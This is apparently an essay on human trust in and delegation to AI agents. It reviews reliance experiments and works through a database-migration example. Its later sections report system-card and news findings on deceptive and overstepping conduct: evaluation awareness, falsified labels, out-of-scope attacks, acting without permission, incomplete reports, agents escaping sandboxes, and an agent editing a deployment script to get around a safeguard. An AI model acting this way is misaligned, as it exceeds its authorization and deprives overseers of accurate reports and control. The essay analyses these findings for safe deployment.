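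Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI is more accurate at identifying skin cancer from images, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). But a patient may not know or believe that the AI is more accurate, so this preference doesn't establish a gap between belief and reliance. The meta-analysis doesn't establish one either because, as MIT Sloan explains, a group of coders rather than the participants rated how capable the AI seemed in each context. It shows that people avoid AI in contexts where outsiders think it less capable, but not whether participants who thought the AI more capable avoided it anyway.

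Qin and colleagues also found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. This is consistent with a gap between what people say and what they do, but the attitude and behaviour results came from different studies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They describe this resistance as rapidly changing and "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

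### A trust questionnaire and fifteen decisions

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) directly compared stated trust with reliance. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office, and 298 completed the study. Each participant saw the records of 15 second-year students, including their grades, family background and debts, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. An AI system also gave a prediction for each student. The researchers had scripted these predictions so that 11 of the 15 were correct, about as accurate as people had been without help in a pilot study.

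About half the participants saw the prediction right away. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. In each group, about half also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. Nobody learned which answers were right until the end.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the system at an average of 3.22 out of 5. They had agreed with it in 73 per cent of cases. Stated trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), so stated trust accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Participants who gave their own answer first changed it in 35 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and how often they did so also had a correlation of 0.25 with trust. Spillner and colleagues concluded that reported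 trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both.

Agreement with an AI is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who would have given the same answers anyway can agree with it without relying on it at all. Agreement can also raise stated trust for a poor reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that a person may trust a system highly because it matches her own views, without having properly assessed its advice.

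### Beliefs about the next answer

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants in the United States looked for grammatical errors, planned a day trip and answered questions about pictures. A scripted AI was right 3 times out of 10 on grammar, 6 out of 10 on trips and 9 out of 10 on pictures. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next item right, and rated their confidence in doing the task themselves. Then they either answered or let the AI answer, and saw the correct answer. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for doing well.

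People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. The odds of delegating rose by about 21 per cent for each 10-point increase in believed AI accuracy and fell by about 14 per cent for each 10-point increase in self-confidence, with the other measure held constant in each case. The threshold rule predicts both effects when the alternative to delegating is doing the task oneself.

But beliefs affected choices much less than the threshold rule predicts. Under that rule, a person would switch from never delegating to always delegating once she thought the AI's chance of success exceeded her own. On the study's figures, someone who delegates half the time when she gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success would delegate only about 64 per cent of the time if she raised that estimate to 80 per cent. People who had more general trust in automation before the experiment also delegated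 more, even after the researchers controlled for their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. This is the study's best sign that something besides belief about the task affects reliance.

Participants' beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which assumes that success at one task is no evidence about success at another.

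Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too slowly. To measure this, the researchers first asked participants how they would revise their estimate after one correct answer and after one error. Suppose someone starts at 70 per cent and says she would go up to 73 after a correct answer and down to 63 after an error. These answers imply that her starting opinion carries as much weight as nine observations. By Bayes' rule, a first error should then lower her estimate by

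0.70 / (9 + 1) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Participants typically moved about half as far as the rule required, which here would be 3.5 points. This is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, which Biswas and colleagues describe as a loss of trust greater than Bayes' rule would justify.

The manager may therefore hesitate even after seeing the agent complete many migrations on test copies, because she hasn't fully updated her estimate of its reliability. In that case, her reliance closely follows her estimate, and the gap is between that estimate and the agent's record.

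### Why stated trust can fail where belief succeeds

Suppose a senior engineer thinks the agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing a job and that she has a 95 per cent chance. A junior engineer puts the agent's chance at 80 per cent and his own at 60. If the stakes are equal, and ignoring the value of their time, she should do the job herself and he should delegate it, even though she rates the agent more highly. Across a large group of such people, trust in the agent could be almost unrelated to reliance on it, although each person would delegate if their estimate of the agent rose far enough.

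This is one way that Spillner and colleagues can be right about the weak correlation and Biswas and colleagues right about the influence of belief. The university experiment offers slight evidence for it. People who knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI but didn't follow its predictions more often. They may also have had more confidence in themselves, though the experiment didn't measure that case by case. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier research and also found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

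The two experiments also measured participants' opinions differently. The trust questionnaire came after all 15 decisions and covered the system as a whole, whereas the belief question came just before each decision and covered the next answer. The university AI was equally accurate for everyone, so people had little reason to form very different opinions of it. In the other experiment, accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 per cent, participants saw the results, and their pay depended on what they chose.

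### General opinions and single cases

In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) examined how general opinions turn into judgements about single cases. They had 240 people consider whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age, education, occupation and working hours. Before starting, participants rated how capable they and the AI were at this kind of task. They then rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case and chose whether to delegate it. They received no feedback and didn't see the AI's predictions.

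Participants who received no extra information rated the AI at about 65 out of 100 in general, but at about 75 on individual cases. Their ratings of themselves didn't differ in this way. Spitzer and Holstein call the shift in favour of the AI "AI optimism" and treat it as a bias. But the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so if we read the ratings as percentages, the case ratings were closer to its actual accuracy. Some of the difference could also come from the scales, since people gave their general opinion on a seven-point scale of agreement and their case ratings on a slider.

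A 10-point difference in people's general opinion of the AI was associated with a difference of about 5 points in their average rating for single cases. General opinion therefore matters, but two people who both call an AI capable can still disagree widely about a particular case.

Without extra information, people's odds of delegating a case to the AI were about 36 per cent higher when they rated themselves 10 points lower on it than they did in general. The odds were only 12 per cent higher when they rated the AI 10 points higher than they did in general. By contrast, beliefs about the AI mattered more than self-confidence in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The lack of feedback here may explain the difference, since participants could sense that a case was hard for them but had little idea how the AI would do.

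The study was exploratory, and the directions of its effects are more credible than their sizes. The regression results imply that participants without extra information typically delegated about 14 per cent of cases, but the plots show rates between roughly 60 and 90 per cent. Spitzer and Holstein analysed changes from people's general opinions, so their study doesn't show how often people who rated the AI above themselves still kept a case instead of delegating it.

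### When the AI improves and stated trust does not

Stated trust can fall even as people experience a system improving. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image with an automated aid across 300 trials. The aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another, but trust declined in both. In a second experiment, where accuracy rose from 70 to 100 per cent, trust increased.

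With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than chance, so it was reasonable for people to lose trust in it at first. Surprisingly, their trust didn't recover when the aid became perfect. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. People may also judge imperfect aids too harshly because they expect them to be flawless, an explanation reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

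Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the first experiment with a direct measure of reliance. Participants decided whether an image had more blue or orange squares, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Among the 80 people in the analysis, stated trust stayed about the same whether the aid improved or got worse. But when they disagreed with the aid, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials when the aid was improving, and fell by about 3 points when it was getting worse. The difference between these trends was statistically clear, although neither trend was clear on its own.

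Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. Another possible explanation requires no change in anyone's opinion of the aid. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time. She is wrong in every disagreement with an aid that is always right, but in only 30 per cent of disagreements with one that is right half the time, independently of her. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so if she switches to the aid's answer whenever she feels unsure, she will switch in a larger share of disagreements as the aid improves.

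A later experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people immediate feedback. The aid's initial accuracy affected their trust, but trust again did not change with later changes in its accuracy. Performance did, but this is weak evidence that people adjusted their reliance, because anyone who accepts a fixed share of an aid's advice scores better when the aid improves.

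Surveys suggest a similar mismatch outside the laboratory. *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, published by the German research institute bidt, cites a global study by Gillespie and others which found that use of AI had increased since 2022 while reported trust in it had fallen. People may be relying on systems they doubt because the systems are useful or hard to avoid, which is the reverse of the manager's position.

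### How noise weakens a correlation

A weak correlation doesn't prove that trust and reliance come from separate states of mind. People use rating scales inconsistently, and a few yes-or-no choices say little about anyone's settled habits. If a is the share of variation in the trust scores that reflects real differences between people, and b is the same share for reliance, then random error reduces the correlation according to

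observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter in the university experiment. If every participant had the same 73 per cent chance of agreeing with the AI on every case, their agreement rates over 15 cases would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5, which implies that only about a sixth of the variance reflects lasting differences between people. That estimate is probably too low, because some cases were presumably easier than others, which would reduce the variation due to chance. Suppose the true share is between a sixth and a third, and that the share for the questionnaire is much higher, at 0.9.

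Under these assumptions, even a perfect relationship between trust and reliance would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.55. Spillner and colleagues compared their result with the usual standard for two measures of the same thing, a correlation above 0.7 or sometimes 0.5. This experiment could hardly have met that standard. Correcting their 0.25 for noise gives a true correlation between 0.45 and 0.65. Agreement and switching correlated at 0.70, but both come from the same choices, so they share the same chance errors.

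The imagined setting may have added more noise. Participants received £3 however well they judged, and no real student was affected, so someone who trusted the AI could ignore it out of boredom without consequence.

Measurement noise could also produce the effect of general trust in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. If a slider captures only part of what someone believes about the AI's accuracy, a questionnaire on trust in automation may capture some of the rest. General trust will then seem to influence delegation separately from belief, even if only belief matters. Noise may also contribute to the slow updating. The Bayesian benchmark depended on people's answers about imagined successes and errors, and the strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Noise in those answers would make people appear less responsive to evidence than they were.

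So a gap remains after researchers measure beliefs, but it is smaller than it appears in the trust questionnaires, and these experiments don't show that a separate attitude causes it. They also don't show that refusals like the manager's are rare, because a person could follow her beliefs about an AI's reliability on hundreds of grammar questions and still not trust it with a task that matters to her.

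### An experiment that could separate belief from trust

Suppose a company asks each of its engineers to decide, for each of 200 jobs, whether to do it herself or give it to an AI agent. The jobs are small and dull, so that nobody keeps one for enjoyment or practice. Each job pays the same bonus if it goes well, whoever does it. Before each choice, the engineer estimates the agent's chance of success and her own, and she earns more the more accurate her estimates prove. She also repeatedly answers several questions about how much she trusts the agent.

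The most informative choices are those where an engineer gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of success and herself 80, but keeps the job. One such choice could be a slip. To check for a consistent pattern, the researchers would compare each engineer's odd-numbered jobs with her even-numbered ones. If engineers who often keep jobs against their own estimates in one half also do so in the other, the gap between their estimates and their choices is stable. If the two halves are unrelated, the gap is probably noise.

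On some jobs, the researchers would replace the agent with a lottery that pays the bonus with the same probability that the engineer gave the agent of succeeding. Fetchenhauer and Dunning made a similar comparison between trusting a person and playing a lottery. If an engineer accepts a 90 per cent lottery but refuses an agent she gives a 90 per cent chance, she is responding to something besides the odds and the payment.

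The last step would be to try changing belief and trust separately. Some randomly chosen engineers would read the agent's full record on such jobs. Others would practise starting jobs and leaving them alone, without learning how they turned out. If reliance depends only on belief, practice should change people's choices only if it also changes their estimates of the agent's reliability. If trust is partly a separate state, as Nguyen's account of the unquestioning attitude suggests, practice could make people delegate more while their estimates stay the same. Researchers would need to repeat the test with larger potential losses, because a gap between belief and trust might appear only when the stakes are high.

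### Changing the workflow

Several experiments have tried to correct reliance by changing how people work with AI. One popular idea is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer, so that they can't accept its advice without thinking. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which this reduced both overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, and reported trust. In another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to decide first.

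In the university experiment, the same change increased overreliance. Participants who answered first had about 58 per cent higher odds of accepting a wrong prediction, although their reported trust was no higher on average. People who had spent time on a first answer seemed more open to the AI's suggestion, whereas the researchers had expected those who cared little about the task to stick with their first answers. All participants saw wrong predictions about the same four students, so this result may not apply to other cases.

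The workflow has to suit the accuracy of both the person and the AI. When participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, their initial answers were right 67 per cent of the time. Final answers across the whole experiment were right 73 per cent of the time, as were the AI's predictions. If an AI is usually more accurate than its users, a workflow that makes them more willing to follow the AI may raise their accuracy, even though they also accept more of its mistakes.

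Explanations changed people's stated trust more than their behavior. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. In neither workflow did explanations have a clear effect on overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong predictions. A company that judged explanations by a trust survey could therefore conclude that they helped or harmed, depending on the workflow, even though they had no detectable effect on overreliance.

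Information about the AI's performance narrowed the gap more. Spitzer and Holstein showed some participants how accurate the AI was for different ages, occupations and so on. The difference between their general opinion of the AI and their ratings for single cases shrank from about 10 points to 3, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Their delegation also followed their case ratings of the AI more closely. A 10-point increase in the rating raised the odds of delegating by about 39 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for people without the information. But the researchers found no clear improvement in how many cases the person and the AI got right together, because people's judgements of the AI were not good enough to improve the results.

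Adding charts of how income varied with age, occupation and the other features brought the difference between general and single-case ratings back to about 8 points. So more information isn't always better, even when all of it is accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. This helps if the algorithm is better than they are and their adjustments are small. The manager could likewise let engineers edit the agent's migration plan before it runs. The company would need to check whether the edits improve the plan, because engineers may become more willing to use the agent while making its work worse.

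The experiments with improving aids also suggest introducing the agent first on jobs it already does well. People would then be less likely to form a poor opinion that later successes fail to correct. But they might carry their good opinion over to jobs it does badly, as participants did between the grammar, trip and picture tasks. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users the AI's record on each kind of task, though they didn't test whether this works.

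## How far an AI system's record supports trust on a new task

The manager has a long record of the agent's code changes but none of its migrations. Suppose she builds one by having the agent migrate copies of 20 of the company's older databases, and an engineer finds all 20 results correct. What she can infer about tonight's migration depends on the number of successes and how closely those jobs resemble this one.

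### What twenty successes show

Assume for the moment that the 20 jobs are a fair sample. If the agent fails at a share f of such jobs, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. By the usual convention, she can rule out any failure rate that would make her run of successes less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate she can't rule out is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 20 migrations without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14 per cent. An agent that fails at nearly one migration in seven would still complete 20 in a row about one time in twenty. For longer runs of n successes, the bound is close to 3/n, so after 100 successes it is about 3 per cent.

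Running the migration with no backup or check makes sense only if the agent fails less than about 0.2 per cent of the time. To get the bound on its failure rate that low, the manager needs about 1,500 rehearsals without a failure, or nearly 2,400 if one fails. At one rehearsal a night, 1,500 would take about four years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so an agent built on the company's newest model could have changed models after 75 nights. The manager could run many rehearsals at once, but she might run out of different databases to rehearse on.

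A 95 per cent bound is a standard of proof, however, and a bet only needs a best estimate. Suppose she starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next job fails at 1/(n + 2). On the earlier figures, she would then need this many clean rehearsals:

| Precaution | Success rate needed | Clean rehearsals needed |
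|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 500 |
| Engineer compares the records before deletion | 97.3% | 36 |
| Tested backup | 80% | 4 |

Someone who already thinks well of the agent because of its code changes would need fewer rehearsals, and someone who knows of failures at other companies would need more. Either way, a backup helps the manager far more than another hundred rehearsals.

These calculations assume that the rehearsals are independent. If the agent migrates the same copy 36 times, she learns a lot about that copy and little about the next database. For example, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would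 answer correctly about 91 per cent of the time. But it might instead always get the same 62.5 per cent right and always miss the rest. Then, even after five correct answers to one question, the chance of a correct answer to a different question would still be 62.5 per cent. The manager should therefore rehearse on a range of different databases, including the ones with the oldest records.

### Longer jobs and higher standards

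The migration would also take a person much longer than most of the 1,000 code changes. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has measured how success falls as tasks get longer. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs.

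A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80 per cent. METR, which tracks both in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80 per cent horizon at only about 3 hours.

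The gap grows quickly as the standard rises. If T is the time a skilled person needs and H is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where b measures how steeply success falls. Horizons of 16 and 3 hours make b about 0.83. An agent with this curve would succeed 98 per cent of the time on jobs that take an engineer nine minutes, but only 69 per cent of the time on a six-hour migration. For a success rate of 99.8 per cent, the job would have to take about half a minute.

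That last figure is unreliable. METR's tasks can't determine the curve so far from its middle, and on the shortest tasks, bad wording may cause more failures than the model's limitations do. The long end is also uncertain. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but they are only 31 of the 228 in its current set, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the true 50 per cent horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is correct, the curve is flatter, and tasks must be even shorter for the model to complete them with very high reliability.

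Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it handles each of the four thousand awkward records correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it will get about four wrong, and it has only a 2 per cent chance of getting them all right. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, but a six-hour migration that repeats one simple step may suit the agent better than the curve suggests.

The time horizon also covers only some kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the tasks behind the original estimates were software engineering or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. METR therefore looked separately at areas such as self-driving and computer use, though much of the data for these was less robust. A migration is at least software work, but a time horizon measured on programming would give the supervisor almost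 no evidence about whether an AI agent could telephone his unhappy customer.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

The agent's 20 rehearsals all ran on copies. A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a database called "test_copy", and behave differently as a result. Researchers call recognizing a test in this way "evaluation awareness".

Suppose the agent skips a slow verification step in 5 per cent of the runs it takes to be live but never in a run it recognizes as a rehearsal, and it recognizes four rehearsals out of five. In 100 rehearsals the manager would see one skipped step on average, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the agent recognized every rehearsal, she would see none even in 1,500.

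OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. With 10,000 runs, Astra's low rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But in 41 per cent of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Given this awareness and only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims fit those of its developers and users.

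To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce that step again while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Serious" covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

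When OpenAI showed a judging model a simulated run beside the original, the judge mistook the simulation for the original 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. Astra still mentioned evaluation in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. After OpenAI removed the tasks where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence about real use than a test built to tempt the model, because people had asked for the work. But removing those tasks accounts only for awareness that the models put into words, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning gives its monitors less information than its predecessor's did.

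One serious flag in 1,600 tasks is below the manager's limit of 0.2 per cent, but she can't use that rate as the agent's failure rate on migrations. An agent that stays within its instructions but misreads every date from before 2000 would raise no flag.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software suppliers that were not part of the exercise. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, which was true. The Institute says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a target as fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to a real one, but it doesn't yet know whether that is the case. OpenAI similarly notes that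 a model may behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than the earlier GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes course. But how often a model recognizes a test doesn't tell us how much that recognition changes its behaviour.

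### Skill and authority

An agent can become better at finishing tasks while becoming worse at staying within what people have allowed it to do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, OpenAI told users they could delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited a test with a difficult or impossible task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI said in the system card that the absence of attacks in this test did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

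The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become more capable at complex tasks but would carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

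OpenAI was in much the same position as the manager. It thought highly of the model's abilities but would not release it to do the work, though it could explain why and she could not.

Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than before to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Persistence helps an agent get past a slow server, but it may also lead the agent to try to get past a refused permission. If the manager scores only completed jobs, a more persistent agent will improve its record, but she will have more reason not to give it the migration.

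Poor reporting can also distort the record itself, because an engineer may be building it from the agent's own reports. Suppose the agent completes 95 of 100 jobs, and in three of the other five its summary leaves out the step it could not do. If she relies on the summaries, she will count 98 successes, so she has to grade the work itself to get an accurate count.

OpenAI kept the underlying model and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, planned to look for the cause of the problems and train later versions by rewarding the right behaviour. It had also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams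 of agents try to escape its research environments, and that the agents found software flaws that let them do it. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in the system card that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So poor reporting, one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, persisted to some degree in GPT-6.2. A company that moved from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 because the newer model does better work would have a new reason to check what the agent tells it.

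### The costs of waiting for proof

The manager should not withhold the migration from the agent until every doubt has gone. For an engineer who has completed 20 migrations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 per cent, the same as for the agent. The manager gave the engineer a 99.9 per cent chance of success. To support that figure to the standard she may be tempted to demand of the agent, she would need to see about 3,000 migrations without a failure, a record no engineer has.

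She can ask the engineer to explain his plan, and she knows from working with people that most of them will stop and call someone if half the records vanish. This may justify some difference in the evidence she asks for. It doesn't justify assuming he is 99.9 per cent reliable, or counting the agent's 2 per cent failure rate against it without asking for the engineer's.

Keeping the task with a person can then be riskier than giving it to the agent. Suppose an engineer working at two in the morning actually fails at 3 per cent of migrations and the agent at 2 per cent. Neither is good enough to work without a backup or a check. But if the migration has to happen that night and neither safeguard is possible, choosing the engineer over the agent raises the chance of losing $500,000 by one percentage point, which costs the company about $5,000 on average.

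Four rehearsals and a tested backup are also a much better purchase than the 1,500 rehearsals that proof would require. If each rehearsal costs $50 in computing and an engineer's time, 1,500 of them cost $75,000. If the agent saves only $1,000 per migration, the company would have to carry out 75 migrations to earn that back, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model long before then.

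If the manager treats every failure in a test as proof that the agent is unsafe, and every success as proof that it knew about the test, no result can count in its favour. She should say what evidence would change her mind. She might accept live runs in which the agent had no power to do serious harm, or rehearsals that an engineer could not tell from live runs. OpenAI's comparison, which excluded runs in which the model mentioned evaluation, is imperfect, but its result could have counted against the model, so it deserves some weight.

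### Work that is hard to check

A database migration is fairly easy to judge because an engineer can compare the two databases. Much of the work people would like to give AI systems, such as research or security analysis, has no known correct answers to check against. If nobody can tell whether a job went well, it can't count toward the system's record.

OpenAI describes a worrying version of this in its discussion of AI models that do AI research. A model could alter the code that evaluates other models, or mislead researchers about how an experiment went. People might see nothing unusual at the time, yet later safety decisions could depend on the result. Watching the model's actions may not be enough to catch this. OpenAI says in the earlier card that a monitor that sees only a model's actions has trouble telling deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability.

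One response is to mix in problems whose answers are already known and see how the system does on those. This measures ability well, but it is good evidence of honesty only if the system treats the planted problems like the rest, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may not. The UK institute found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research in a simulated AI company, but it warned that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviour and that models may act differently outside a simulation.

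The case for deferring anyway is that organizations already depend on human research, which is also hard to check. If an AI system seems to be the better researcher, refusing its help means accepting worse work that is no easier to check. This argument is strongest when people can find errors before they do much damage. A company loses a week if an agent recommends an unpromising experiment, but if the agent designs the test that will decide whether its own successor is safe, an error could go unnoticed for years and affect every later decision. The high average quality of the agent's work is then a weak reason to defer. In such cases it is sensible to treat the agent's work as advice and have people, or a system from another developer, reproduce the part on which the decision depends.

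Some hard tasks have parts that are easy to check. When an agent merges customer records, there may be nobody who can judge every merge, but an engineer can confirm that the number of invoices and the total owed haven't changed. These checks won't catch the agent wrongly merging two customers with the same name, so the manager might forbid merging and accept some duplicate records.

### Extending delegation in steps

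She should begin by comparing the record with the task, feature by feature.

| | 1,000 code changes | 20 rehearsals | Live migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Small edits | Migrations | Migration |
| Time a skilled person needs | Mostly minutes | Hours | Hours |
| Engineer reviews it before it takes effect | Yes | Not needed | Only if she arranges it |
| Agent can delete live data | No | No | Yes |
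| Someone can undo it | Yes | Yes | Only with a backup |

Unlike the code changes, the rehearsals match the migration in kind and length. But neither record includes a job in which the agent could destroy something. If the model, its instructions or its permissions have changed since the rehearsals, she may need to repeat some of the rehearsals.

The next job should be a real one that the company can reverse. For example, the agent could migrate a small live database that has a tested backup, with the old copy left in place for a month. If the agent behaves differently when the data are real, the company can find out while it is still able to undo the migration. OpenAI also introduced Astra internally in stages, requiring the model to pass alignment tests before any internal use and restricting it at first. It then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent, with monitors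 that alert people who can stop its work.

Limits on permissions should be explicit, because their wording can greatly affect how often a system breaches them, though instructions alone don't prevent every breach. When the UK institute ruled out internet access more clearly in its hacking exercise, Astra's out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written policy on when to ask for approval reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra and from 38 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

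They work better with a safeguard the agent can't change. In one of the serious cases from OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. The manager should therefore keep the power to delete in an account the agent can't use, and have an engineer release it once the comparison is complete.

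Before the first run, she should also write down what would change her mind. She might decide to let the agent do live migrations with an engineer's check after 36 clean rehearsals on different databases, or after 73 if one fails. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of passing the first 36. An agent that fails 2 per cent of the time, which is good enough for checked work, would have a 48 per cent chance, so she should run more rehearsals after a failure before giving up on it. Experiments have found that users of AI systems are slow to update their views, and setting the numbers early guards against this. It also stops her from dismissing a failure because the file was unusual.

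Actions outside the agent's permissions need a different rule. If the agent misreads a date, she can correct its instructions and return to rehearsals. But if it uses a password nobody gave it, she should withdraw live access at once, even if the migration had no errors, and restore access only after someone has found the cause and blocked the way it got the password. She should do the same if the agent's report leaves out a failed step, because she needs accurate reports to apply any of these rules.

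She may never let the agent work overnight without a backup or a check. If she doesn't, the agent will still do the migrations, and the company will pay an engineer $300 each time to compare the records.
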